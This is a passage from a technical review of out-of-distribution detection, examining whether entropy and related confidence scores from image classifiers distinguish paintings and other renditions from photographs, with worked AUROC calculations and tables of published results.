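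Entropy separates the clothing from even the ambiguous digits better than chance, though weakly, so Mukhoti and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it can't separate clothing from digits. Half of the test digits were ambiguous, so the AUROC of 84% is the average of the AUROCs against ordinary and ambiguous digits. The AUROC against ordinary digits can't exceed 100%, so the AUROC against ambiguous digits must be at least 68%.

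Clean benchmarks hide the problem because almost every familiar image in them has one obvious label. An ensemble's entropy is the average entropy of its members, which reflects ambiguity, plus their disagreement. If the familiar images have almost no ambiguity, high entropy usually comes from disagreement, so entropy looks like a good detector of unfamiliar images. Mukhoti and colleagues listed recent papers that used entropy or confidence for this purpose and found that none had examined whether ambiguity was confounding the results.

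They also show that a single network can be unreliable on exactly the images that disagreement within an ensemble marks as unfamiliar. Suppose a photograph and a painting have the same total entropy in an ensemble, but the members disagree more about the painting. The members' average entropy must then be lower for the painting, so at least one member gives the painting a lower entropy than the photograph. A detector that used only that member would wrongly rank the painting as more familiar than the photograph.

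The proposed solution, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, uses a second score. Before its last layer, a network turns each image into a list of numbers called features. After training, Mukhoti and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and measured how densely the training images covered the region around a new image. Images in sparse regions count as unfamiliar, and entropy then shows which of the familiar ones are ambiguous. In one of the three networks, they also limited how much each layer could stretch the differences between inputs. For that network the AUROC rose from 83.0% with entropy to 99.9% with feature density, so its features contained information about unfamiliarity that the entropy did not. The other two networks reached only 71% and 89% with feature density.

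Real photographs can be ambiguous too. Many ImageNet images show objects from several classes, although each has only one label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images and compared them with the new-class photographs of ImageNet-OOD. Predictions were much more uncertain for the multi-label photographs than for other ImageNet photographs, and the AUROC for telling the multi-label photographs from the new classes was only about 60%.

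Removing multi-label images from the test, as advised earlier, makes it easier to measure the effect of style, but a threshold set on the remaining photographs will cause more false alarms in use. Suppose the threshold flags 5% of clear photographs and 50% of ambiguous ones. If a tenth of the photographs that users submit are ambiguous, the false-alarm rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%, almost double the 5% target. The experimenter should therefore measure the effect of style on clear photographs but choose the threshold using unfiltered photographs.

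Besides the ambiguous photographs, some high-entropy ones are dark or blurred, and others show a known class from an angle that was rare in the training data. If the classifier gets these wrong, flagging them helps anyone who wants to catch mistakes.

### Paintings that the classifier recognises

A low-entropy painting with the right label is usually a success for the classifier, even though the detector misses it. A threshold low enough to flag it would also flag photographs with equally low entropies, so someone who needs to detect every change of source needs a different score.

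A classifier might label a painted horse correctly because of the meadow behind it rather than the horse itself. We can test for this by covering the horse and computing the prediction again. If the classifier still predicts "horse" with low entropy, the background was enough to produce the label, and the painting is poor evidence that the classifier can recognise painted horses.

### Paintings that the classifier gets confidently wrong

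Confident mistakes are the most worrying group because the detector fails on them under all three goals if the subject belongs to a new class. Li and colleagues produced some with a small network trained on only two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, automobiles and trucks. When they gave it photographs of dogs, it labelled many "truck" with high confidence. Its confidence for dogs overlapped completely with its confidence for real trucks, so no entropy threshold could have separated the two groups.

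The last layer of a typical classifier shows how this can happen. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of features for an image $x$, each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, $z_k = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k$. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits:

$$z_j - z_k = (w_j - w_k) \cdot \phi(x) + b_j - b_k$$

With two classes, there is only one difference between class scores, so the entropy depends on a single weighted sum of the features. Any image with a large enough value of that sum gets a confident prediction, whatever its individual features are. With seven classes, there are six independent differences, so the entropy depends on six weighted sums. ResNet-18, a common small network, has 512 features, so there are at least 506 independent directions in which the features can change without changing the entropy. A painting can differ from every training photograph in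 all of these directions and still have the same entropy as an ordinary photograph of a horse.

To investigate a particular mistake, the experimenter can find the training photographs of the predicted class whose features are closest to the painting's. If the classifier labels a painted dog "horse" and the closest photographs all show brown horses on grass, colour and background are the likely causes. The experimenter can test these by recolouring the dog or replacing the grass.

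#### Whether texture is to blame

Paint changes the texture of almost everything, so a classifier that relies on texture might mistake a roughly painted dog for an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues popularised the idea that classifiers rely on texture in 2019, using images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) reports that the test used 1,280 such images, made from 160 shape images and 48 texture images. Networks trained on ImageNet chose the texture's class more often than the shape's, while people more often chose the shape's.

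The result has several weaknesses. It is based only on answers that match the shape or the texture, so a network with 8% of answers matching the shape and 2% matching the texture gets the same result as one with 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks, the standard type at the time, choose from all their labels, on average only 4% of answers matched the shape and 21% matched the texture, so most matched neither. People also agreed much less about an image's texture than about its shape, so some of the textures may have been hard to recognise.

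The test also measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, whereas a painting of a dog normally has no elephant texture competing with its shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time from 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupts the overall shape, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes such as ears and wheels. With the finer grid, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 with a more modern training procedure kept 62%, so the large drop isn't a fixed property of the architecture.

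Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling an image may destroy more information than smoothing it. They measured how much blurring and warping each reduced the separation between classes, using a fixed set of image measurements that didn't come from any of the tested networks. At equal reductions, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape. This comparison is fairer, but it depends on whether the fixed measurements are equally sensitive to damage to shape and texture. Whether networks rely more on texture or shape is still an open question, and the answer seems to depend on how researchers equate the two kinds of damage.

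Testing whether texture causes the classifier's mistakes on paintings is safer than assuming that it does. The experimenter can slightly smooth the paintings that the classifier confidently mislabelled, along with photographs of the same classes. If the classifier then labels many of the paintings correctly and its labels for the photographs don't change, brushwork probably caused the mistakes. The photographs are needed because smoothing also removes information that the classifier could have used.

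#### Why confidence need not fall with distance

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of networks become more certain, rather than less, as their inputs become less like the training data, if the inputs can become arbitrarily large. These networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

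A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input, $z(x) = Vx + a$. Now multiply every number in an input $x$ by a factor $\alpha$ and keep increasing it. The proof uses the fact that beyond some value of $\alpha$, the input stays in one region for good. If $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ is then

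$$z_k - z_j = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j) \cdot x + a_k - a_j$$

As long as no two rows of $V$ are identical, almost every input has one class whose logit exceeds all the others by a gap that grows in proportion to $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ increases, that class's probability approaches 1 and the entropy approaches 0. For example, with two classes and a gap of $0.5\alpha$, the entropy is 0.66 nats at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.04 at $\alpha = 10$. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature doesn't prevent this, because the gap still grows without limit.

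Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. A painting has the same range as a photograph and is unfamiliar because of how its pixels are arranged, so the theorem doesn't explain why a classifier mislabels a particular painting. But it does show that this kind of network doesn't automatically give high-entropy predictions far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which compute their logits from distances to the training examples, do give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

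### Label uncertainty and unfamiliarity

Li and colleagues attribute the errors in both groups to the fact that entropy measures uncertainty about an image's label, not about its source. The network may be unsure how to label an ambiguous photograph even though the photograph is familiar, and it may confidently label an unfamiliar image of a dog as a truck. On this view, a better threshold or a slightly different formula can't solve the problem.

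They tested 14 networks, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, on three sets of unfamiliar images: ImageNet-OOD, a collection of textures and one of plants and animals. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, MSP wrongly accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average. Entropy and two scores based on the raw logits also accepted more than 60%. For one class of textures, "striped", all the scores performed close to chance.

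A similar test on text is closer to the painted dog example, because the labels stayed the same and the type of material changed. The classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It had trained on many kinds of writing, and the unfamiliar examples were image captions. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples, the entropy detector accepted 95.7% of the unfamiliar ones, so it was no better than chance.

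Li and colleagues then examined several popular ways to improve detection, including larger networks, training on outliers and measuring disagreement.

Larger networks and more training data help. Across 54 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally had a higher AUROC. But even with the largest network's features, a linear classifier trained to tell ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-OOD images had an AUROC more than five percentage points short of perfect. The researchers call this error irreducible, although a more flexible classifier might reduce it. Some of the best networks had also trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come, so their results partly reflect earlier exposure to the "unfamiliar" classes.

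Outlier exposure adds a set of unfamiliar images to the training data and trains the network to give every class equal probability on them. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, it improved detection of most sets of new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. For paintings, outlier exposure might make a detector flag more painted dogs by making the classifier worse at recognising them.

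Disagreement among models shrinks as training data grows, because fewer models fit the data. But dogs remain unfamiliar to a classifier of cars and trucks, however many cars and trucks it has trained on. Li and colleagues tested how this affects detection by keeping a network's features fixed and estimating the range of last layers that fit the data. Detection got worse as the training set grew, approaching that of a single model. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary ensembles, whose members are trained separately from the first layer to the last and can learn different features.

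### The limit on disagreement in an ensemble

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, make a related case against ensembles. They begin with the limit mentioned earlier, that disagreement among $M$ members can't exceed $\log M$. The reason is that the average probability of class $k$ is at least $p_{m,k}/M$, because member $m$ alone contributes that much. So the ratio $p_{m,k}/\bar p_k$ is at most $M$, and its logarithm is at most $\log M$. Disagreement is an average of these logarithms, so it can't exceed $\log M$ either. They derive a matching limit for the total entropy:

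$$L \le H(\bar p) \le L + \log M, \qquad L = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log\big(\max_m p_{m,k}\big)$$

For each class, $L$ uses the member that gives that class the highest probability. With $M = 5$ members, $\log M$ is 1.61 nats. Aldomà and colleagues infer that slightly and extremely unfamiliar images may get similar scores, and that disagreement among the members can't reveal an error they all share.

The point about shared errors is right, but the maximum is a weak objection. Five members reach it only if no two of them give any probability to the same class. A score with a maximum can also separate two sets perfectly, as MSP can even though it never exceeds 1. Separation depends on whether familiar and unfamiliar images get the same values below the maximum.

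To check this, the researchers trained ensembles of five small networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers from SVHN. The share of house numbers increased with entropy, but many CIFAR-10 images also had high entropy, so rejecting all high-entropy images would have rejected those too. Disagreement between the networks was not consistently higher for the house numbers. It also tended to rise with the networks' average entropy, so the two parts of the entropy were not independent signals of unfamiliarity and ambiguity. Average entropy worked better than disagreement for deciding which images to reject.

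Aldomà and colleagues seem wrong to describe the concentration of house numbers at high entropies as "a prevalence effect, not a discriminative one". If entropy carried no information about the source, house numbers would make up about 20% of the images at every entropy. Their larger share at high entropies means that entropy does discriminate, though not well enough to identify individual images. The networks were also only about 68% accurate on CIFAR-10, so their uncertainty about many familiar images is unsurprising.

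When the researchers swapped up to half of the "cat" and "dog" labels in the training data, average entropy rose while disagreement stayed about the same, as expected under the usual interpretation. Comparing the two quantities across groups of photographs can therefore be informative, even if it can't identify the cause for a single image. Detection was worse when the researchers replaced the house numbers with noisy CIFAR-10 images. The noisy images are more like paintings of known classes than the house numbers are, since only their appearance had changed.

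### Whether entropy can still be useful

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that a detector doesn't have to measure unfamiliarity directly. Doctors use thermometers to look for infections because fever and infection often occur together. Entropy could similarly help detect unfamiliar images wherever such images tend to make the classifier uncertain about the label.

The evidence supports this reply for some pairs of datasets. Mukhoti and colleagues tested a much stronger network than Aldomà and colleagues did on the same two collections. It classified 96% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the entropy of its predictions separated these images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 94.4%. An ensemble of five such networks raised the AUROC to 97.7%, so ensembling can help in practice despite the theoretical objections.

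This usefulness doesn't carry over reliably to other datasets. The same type of network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes rather than ten, classified 80% of familiar images correctly and had an AUROC of only 77.4% on the same house numbers. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, entropy had an AUROC of 50.7% on ImageNet-O, a set of images from new classes that researchers selected to fool classifiers. Feature density, the other score from Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, reached only 59.4% on the same set.

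For paintings, the sorted images can be used to test the reply directly. The experimenter takes clear photographs and paintings of the same known classes, then computes one AUROC for the paintings that the classifier labels correctly and another for those it labels incorrectly. If both are well above 50%, entropy rises with the change of style even when the classifier labels the painting correctly. If only the second is high, entropy rises mainly when the classifier makes a mistake.

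The second pattern would make the overall result depend on the classifier's accuracy on paintings. Suppose the AUROC is 50% for correctly labelled paintings and 90% for mislabelled ones. The overall AUROC is then 70% if the classifier labels half of the paintings correctly, and 54% if it labels 90% of them correctly. The detector would look much worse with the more accurate classifier, even though it separated mislabelled paintings from photographs equally well in both cases.

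## What has been measured on paintings and other artwork

Many tests on artwork resemble the one with photographs and paintings, but few used entropy. Most used the maximum softmax probability (MSP) or a score based on the raw logits, and researchers disagreed about which images a detector should flag. A published figure is therefore useful for comparison only if it comes from a test with the same score, images and goal.

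### Mean entropies of photographs and paintings

Tomei, Cornia and colleagues (2018) made the most direct comparison in *Art2Real*. They built a program that turns paintings into images that look like photographs, and tested whether a classifier was less uncertain about these images than about the original paintings. They used a ResNet-152, a large network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and averaged the entropy of its predictions separately for the paintings and the generated images.

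| Images | Mean entropy |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 3.99 |
| Paintings turned into "photographs" by Art2Real | 4.50 |
| Paintings | 4.81 |
| Paintings turned into "photographs" by Cycle-GAN, an earlier program | 4.81 |
| Photographs restyled as paintings | 5.39 |

The classifier's mean entropy was 0.82 higher for paintings than for photographs. Two other networks, which outline and locate objects, also had higher mean entropies on the paintings. But the paper gives only means, which don't show how much the histograms overlap, and it doesn't state the base of the logarithm. An entropy of 3.99 is equivalent to about 54 equally likely classes if measured in nats, or about 16 if measured in bits.

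The network was very uncertain about the photographs, probably because their subjects fit ImageNet's classes poorly. They were landscapes from Flickr and faces of celebrities, whereas ImageNet has only a few classes for scenery, such as "lakeside", and none for faces. The comparison therefore suggests that style can raise entropy further when the subject is already unfamiliar, but it provides little evidence about paintings of known classes.

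Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the two sets had different mixtures of subjects. Half of the photographs collected for the project were of faces, but only about a quarter of the artworks were portraits. The other artworks were landscapes, Japanese ukiyo-e pictures and works by Monet, Cézanne and Van Gogh. If the network's predictions had lower entropy for faces than for landscapes, the difference in subjects alone would have raised the mean entropy for the artworks.

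The restyled photographs mostly avoid this problem, because a program made them by applying the style of a painting to the same kinds of photographs. Their mean entropy was 1.40 higher than that of the photographs. But restyling can leave visible flaws that real paintings don't have. These flaws may raise entropy, since the output of DRIT, another program for making paintings look like photographs, had a mean entropy of 5.14, higher than that of the paintings it started from. An experimenter who uses restyled photographs in place of real paintings may therefore overestimate the effect of paint.

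The Cycle-GAN result shows that images can become more like photographs by one measure without a change in mean entropy. Tomei and colleagues also measured the distance between each set of images and the real photographs, using features from a different network. On average, this distance fell from 118 for the paintings to 66 for Cycle-GAN's versions, but the mean entropy stayed at 4.81. Art2Real's versions had a lower entropy, which the researchers describe as better performance by the classifier. However, they didn't check whether the classifier's predictions were right, so it could also have been making mistakes with more confidence.

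### How well classifiers recognise artwork

Some of the uncertainty about paintings comes from mistakes, so it helps to know how often classifiers recognise a painted subject. In *The Cross-Depiction Problem*, Cai, Corradi and colleagues (2015) introduced Photo-Art-50, a collection of 50 classes with 90 to 138 images each, about half of them photographs and half artwork. They tested several older recognition methods and a classifier that used features from AlexNet, an early deep network. Every method did best on photographs alone, and all but one did significantly worse on photographs and artwork together. Accuracy fell further when methods trained only on photographs had to recognise drawings. Methods that modelled how the parts of an object fit together tended to cope better.

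Cai and colleagues also cite an experiment by Crowley and Zisserman in which a program searched a collection of paintings for 11 kinds of object. Of its top five results, 98% were correct when it had learned from paintings and 66% when it had learned from photographs.

Later networks are more accurate, at least with few classes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Semantic OOD Detection in Unseen Domains*, trained networks on three of the four PACS domains and tested them on the fourth, with one of the seven classes held out as unknown. With ordinary training, accuracy on the known classes was 87.9% when tested on paintings and 96.3% when tested on photographs. The network tested on paintings had trained on cartoons and sketches as well as photographs, so one trained on photographs alone might do worse.

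With 1,000 classes to choose from, accuracy can fall much further. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large comparison of detectors, that a ResNet-50 labelled 76.2% of 45,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. They then added about 50,000 images of the same classes, of which 30,000 were the artwork, toys and other renditions in ImageNet-R and the rest were digitally corrupted photographs and newly collected photographs from ImageNetV2. Accuracy on the combined set fell to 54.4%. If every image counts equally, the network labelled only about 35% of the added images correctly.

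If the goal is to catch mistakes, flagging a rendition is often the right decision for a ResNet-50. That may not be true of networks trained on web images. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, got better results on ImageNet-R after pretraining on Instagram pictures. Any detection result should therefore include the classifier's accuracy on the paintings.

### Renditions against photographs of new classes

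Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to find out whether detectors respond more to a new class or to a new style. They needed photographs that showed new classes but otherwise looked like ImageNet's, so they took them from ImageNet-21K, which also contains the usual 1,000 classes.

Some categories in the larger collection overlap with the 1,000 known classes. "Frozen dessert", for example, includes pictures of ice cream, which is a known class. The researchers therefore removed the known classes and every category broader or narrower than one of them. They also removed all living things, because the official hierarchy misses some relationships, such as the one between "herbivore" and "cattle". Next, they removed categories that a classifier might reasonably treat as unusual examples of a known class, like the cat shown to a classifier of dogs and vehicles.

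Some of the remaining categories had new names but looked like known ones. People can hardly tell a viola from a violin in a photograph, and nearly all pictures labelled "aqualung" show scuba divers. The researchers spent 20 hours choosing 637 categories that people could distinguish from the known ones, and another six hours removing mislabelled images.

This selection makes it unlikely that a "new" image shows a known class. However, the known classes include many animals and the new classes include none. This difference in subject matter may affect how hard the two groups are to tell apart.

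The main experiment used four sets of images of known classes: ordinary ImageNet photographs, the digitally corrupted photographs in ImageNet-C, the renditions in ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of 50,000 sketches. In each test, the photographs of new classes were the unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC for three scores, averaged over 13 networks trained on ImageNet. Energy, the third score, is

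$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

and a higher value means a less familiar image. Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not MSP or entropy.

| Images of known classes | Goal | MSP | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | New classes | 79.8% | 80.5% | 79.9% |
| Corrupted photographs | New classes | 55.5% | 52.3% | 51.5% |
| Renditions | New classes | 48.0% | 40.4% | 38.9% |
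| Sketches | New classes | 46.4% | 41.0% | 39.9% |
| Photographs | Mistakes | 86.9% | 84.1% | 83.1% |
| Corrupted photographs | Mistakes | 80.8% | 76.9% | 75.5% |
| Renditions | Mistakes | 76.1% | 68.9% | 66.4% |
| Sketches | Mistakes | 76.8% | 72.6% | 70.9% |

When renditions served as the familiar images, MSP ranked a new-class photograph as more unfamiliar than a rendition in slightly less than half of the pairs. Energy did so in 39%, so it usually ranked the rendition of a known class as more unfamiliar. Neither score would be useful for accepting familiar subjects in any style while flagging only new ones.

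#### Why the results are compatible

MSP's AUROC falls from 79.8% to 48.0% because the familiar images change from ordinary photographs to renditions, while the new-class photographs stay the same. MSP scores were fairly high for most of the ordinary photographs but much lower for the renditions, which on the whole scored about as low as the new classes.

The 48.0% and the 76.1% come from the same two sets of images. However, a detector of new classes should accept renditions that the classifier mislabels, while a detector of mistakes should flag them.

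Let $a$ be the share of known-class images that the classifier labels correctly. The AUROC for new classes is then an average of two others:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{new}} = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $A_{\text{right}}$ compares the new classes with correctly labelled images, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ compares them with mislabelled ones. Yang and colleagues report that, on ordinary photographs, MSP scored a new-class image as more unfamiliar than a correctly labelled one in 86.9% of pairs, but more unfamiliar than a mislabelled one in only 54.7%. The classifier labels most ordinary photographs correctly, so the average stays close to 86.9%.

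Mislabelled images have a much larger weight with renditions. In an invented example, a classifier labels 400 of 1,000 renditions correctly and is also tested on 1,000 photographs of new classes. If $A_{\text{right}}$ is 71% and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is 33%, the AUROC for new classes is 0.4 × 71% + 0.6 × 33%, or 48%.

When the goal is to catch mistakes, the 600 mislabelled renditions join the new-class photographs as images to flag. Suppose they look more unfamiliar than the correctly labelled renditions in 85% of pairs. The AUROC is then

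$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 71\% + 600 \times 85\%}{1{,}600} = 76\%$$

The same scores on the same images can therefore look useless for one goal and reasonably good for the other.

#### Renditions that the classifier recognises

Classification mistakes don't explain all of the extra uncertainty about renditions. For each score, Yang and colleagues found the threshold that flagged 75% of the new-class photographs, then checked how many correctly labelled images it also flagged. The MSP threshold flagged 18% of the correctly labelled ImageNet photographs and 41.9% of the correctly labelled renditions. The energy threshold flagged 19.3% and 61.2%, respectively.

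MSP therefore tends to fall with a change of style even when the classifier gets the label right. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the photographs cover 1,000 classes and the renditions only 200, but the difference is large. It is an open question whether entropy behaves the same way on paintings alone. Yang and colleagues also plotted the full distributions of seven scores for renditions and new-class photographs, but entropy was not one of them.

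#### Comparing images at equal distances

Renditions might look more unfamiliar than ImageNet-OOD photographs only because they are further from ImageNet. To check this, Yang and colleagues measured each image's distance to its nearest neighbour in ImageNet, using features from a separate network trained on other photographs without labels. They split the renditions and the ImageNet-OOD photographs into 100 groups each, with images at similar distances grouped together, and computed an AUROC for each group against ordinary ImageNet photographs.

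As expected, more distant groups were easier to detect. But at similar distances, energy and two scores based on the network's features, ViM and ReAct, detected renditions better than new classes. The researchers fitted a straight line to the results for each collection. For energy, the lines started at an AUROC of about 86% for renditions and 77% for new classes, and the 95% confidence intervals were far apart. For MSP, the intervals overlapped, so this test showed no clear difference in how well it detected renditions and new classes.

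The test makes it less likely that renditions are easier to detect only because they are further away. However, it assumes that one network's features measure changes of style and class on the same scale. A network less sensitive to style than to class would place a radically restyled picture of a dog close to a photograph of one, so equal distances would not mean equally large changes of style and class. The starting points of the lines are also extrapolations, since no rendition lies at a distance of zero.

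The researchers use a photograph of an ostrich to show how sensitive these scores are. Zooming in on the bird lowered the classifier's confidence only from nearly 100% to 98%. Before the zoom, all the scores ranked the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Afterwards, MSP still ranked it above 95% of them, but energy ranked it above only 84%, and ViM and ReAct above about 61%. This is only one picture, but it shows that framing, like brushwork, can affect a score.

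#### A check with untrained networks

Yang and colleagues also tried several detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has not learned from any images, so the detectors should not rank any kind of image as more familiar than another, and every AUROC should be about 50%. It was about 50% for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors tended to rank blurred photographs as unfamiliar, and noisy photographs and renditions as familiar.

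The check shows that a score can depend on simple properties of an image, such as blur, even in an untrained network. This bias can't explain the main result for renditions, because the untrained networks made renditions look familiar, whereas the trained ones made them look unfamiliar.

Someone testing photographs and paintings can run the same check in a few minutes. If an untrained copy of the classifier gives paintings different entropies from photographs, the two sets differ in some low-level property worth investigating. The difference may come from the paintings themselves, or from scanning or compression.

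#### Detectors that seemed better than they were

The study also found that covariate shift partly explained the good results of some newer detectors. On OpenImage-O, a set of new-class images from another source, the detector ASH-B had an AUROC of 90.1%, compared with 84.6% for MSP. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B no longer led, with 79.5% to MSP's 79.8%. Among the images on which the scores differed most, ASH-B tended to flag pictures containing text, and ViM tended to flag pictures that looked like textures.

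In a test with paintings, the photographs of unknown classes should come from the same source as the photographs of known ones. Otherwise a detector may appear to detect an unknown class, such as violins, when it is only detecting that the photographs came from a different website.

### Benchmarks that include restyled images

The *OpenOOD v1.5* comparison tests each of nearly 40 methods in two ways. In the standard test, the familiar images are ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the second, called full-spectrum detection, about 50,000 altered and newly collected images also count as familiar. Both tests use the same unfamiliar images, divided into a group of two collections chosen to be difficult and an easier group that includes textures, plants and animals.

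Zhang and colleagues argue that the second test better reflects what people want, since a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurry dog something new. Switching to that test lowered the AUROC of a ResNet-50 with MSP from 76.0% to 60.8% on the hard group and from 85.2% to 72.3% on the easier one. Most other methods also lost more than ten percentage points on the hard group.

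The second figure in each pair still includes the ordinary photographs, so it understates the problem with the added images. AUROC is an average over the familiar images, so we can estimate it for the added images alone. If each image counts once, the added images make up 53% of the familiar set, and their AUROC is about 47% on the hard group and 61% on the easier one. The 47% is close to the 48.0% that Yang and colleagues found for renditions, but it isn't a result for artwork alone, because two fifths of the added images are photographs.

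#### New classes within an unseen style

In both studies, the familiar images include artwork, but the unfamiliar ones are mostly ordinary photographs. This arrangement is the hardest for a detector of new classes, because the change of style makes the familiar images look unfamiliar. It does not show whether a detector could tell a painting of a violin from a painting of a dog.

The PACS experiments by Wang and colleagues address that question more directly. Images of known and unknown classes both came from a domain that the network hadn't trained on. The researchers repeated the test with each of the four domains as the new one, and with different classes held out until at least 40% had served as the unknown class. With ordinary training, the average AUROC was 78.0% for MSP and 80.1% for energy.

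New classes can therefore still be detectable when every test image has an unfamiliar style. But the average covers photographs, cartoons and sketches as well as paintings, with no separate figure for paintings. The networks had also trained on three styles, so they may depend less on style than a network trained only on photographs.

Feature density worked well for Mukhoti and colleagues on handwritten digits and clothing, but its average AUROC here was only 55.6%. A likely reason is that restyled images of known classes, like images of new classes, fall in regions with few training images, so density does little to separate the two.

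#### Models that learn from images and text

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with the name of each class.

The researchers divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 500 known and 500 unknown ones, splitting similar classes between the two groups. For example, Dalmatians were known and Great Pyrenees dogs were unknown. In a second version of the test, they added renditions, corrupted photographs and ImageNetV2 photographs to both groups. Renditions made up about 30% of the images in each group, so an image's style was of little use in predicting whether its class was known.

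The simplest method, MCM, is equivalent to MSP applied to CLIP's class probabilities. Its AUROC fell from 74.3% to 68.8% when the researchers added the altered images. The AUROC of all nine methods fell by about four to seven percentage points, and their ranking hardly changed. The best method, which also learned descriptions of what an image is not, fell from 81.0% to 75.1%.

These losses are smaller than the 15 points that MSP lost on the hard group in *OpenOOD v1.5*, but that doesn't show CLIP is less affected by style. Noda and colleagues altered both the familiar and the unknown images, whereas Zhang and colleagues added altered images only to the familiar set. The two tests also used different unknown classes. CLIP was also trained on a huge collection of web images that probably included a lot of artwork, so paintings may not have been unfamiliar to it.

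### Flagging the change of style

A detector meant to flag any change of source should flag renditions of known classes. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* tested this with a ViT-B/16, a network that processes an image as a grid of small patches. The researchers compared 14 scores that can be computed from a trained classifier. The familiar images were ImageNet photographs, and the unfamiliar ones were four sets of altered or newly collected images of the same classes.

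| Images to flag | MSP | MSP after temperature scaling | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs (ImageNetV2) | 57.5% | 57.4% | 57.9% |
| AI-generated pictures (GenImage) | 59.2% | 58.8% | 56.0% |
| Corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C) | 74.7% | 75.2% | 76.3% |
| Renditions (ImageNet-R) | 67.0% | 77.4% | 87.1% |

On the first two sets, which the researchers class as small shifts, every score was close to chance. The best reached 58.6% on the new photographs and 60.5% on the generated pictures. Most scores did much better on the larger shifts. GEN, a score that uses a generalised form of entropy, reached 82.7% on renditions, but the comparison doesn't include ordinary entropy.

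MSP's result on renditions looks doubtful. Temperature scaling changed its AUROC by half a point or less on the other three sets, but by more than ten points on renditions. The scaling may have reversed the order of many images in that set, or the calculation may contain an error. Until someone repeats the measurement, it's safer to treat MSP's AUROC on renditions as somewhere between 67% and 77%.

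The finding that larger shifts are easier to detect is partly true by definition, since the researchers say their distinction between small and large shifts mainly reflects how hard the shift is to detect. They also measured distances between the sets in the network's features, but several of the scores are based on those same features.

ImageNetV2 can serve as a control for artwork because it changes the source of the images but not the medium. MSP separates its newer photographs from the original ones with an AUROC of 57.5%, so a new source raises uncertainty a little. Renditions raise it considerably more, so a new source alone probably doesn't explain the increase.

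Training a detector on examples of the shift can give much better results, but not always on artwork. DisCoPatch, which was trained this way, had an AUROC above 90% on both ImageNetV2 and the generated pictures, but only 72.0% on renditions. That was lower than most of the scores that needed no such training.

### Choosing a figure for comparison

The best figure to compare with a new result depends on which groups of images the experimenter is comparing. All the results in the table are AUROCs except the mean entropies.

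| Images to accept | Images to flag | Closest result | Model and score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, known classes | Renditions, known classes | 67% to 77% | ViT-B/16, MSP | *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* |
| Photographs, known classes | Photographs, new classes | 79.8% | 13 ImageNet networks, MSP | Yang and colleagues |
| Renditions, known classes | Photographs, new classes | 48.0% | 13 ImageNet networks, MSP | Yang and colleagues |
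| Unseen style, known classes | Same style, new classes | 78.0% | Networks trained on three PACS domains, MSP | Wang and colleagues |
| Photographs, mostly poor fits to the classes | Paintings, mostly poor fits to the classes | Means of 3.99 and 4.81 | ResNet-152, entropy | Tomei and colleagues |

An experimenter who has saved the logits can compute both MSP and entropy, and so compare results that use the same score. The two scores can differ more with ImageNet's 1,000 classes than with the seven in PACS. For example, when the top probability is 0.5, the way the remaining probability is divided among the other classes can change the entropy by up to 3.45 nats on ImageNet, but only 0.90 on PACS. An AUROC for MSP on ImageNet therefore does not reliably predict the AUROC for entropy on the same images.

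## Changing the score, the model or the number of images judged together

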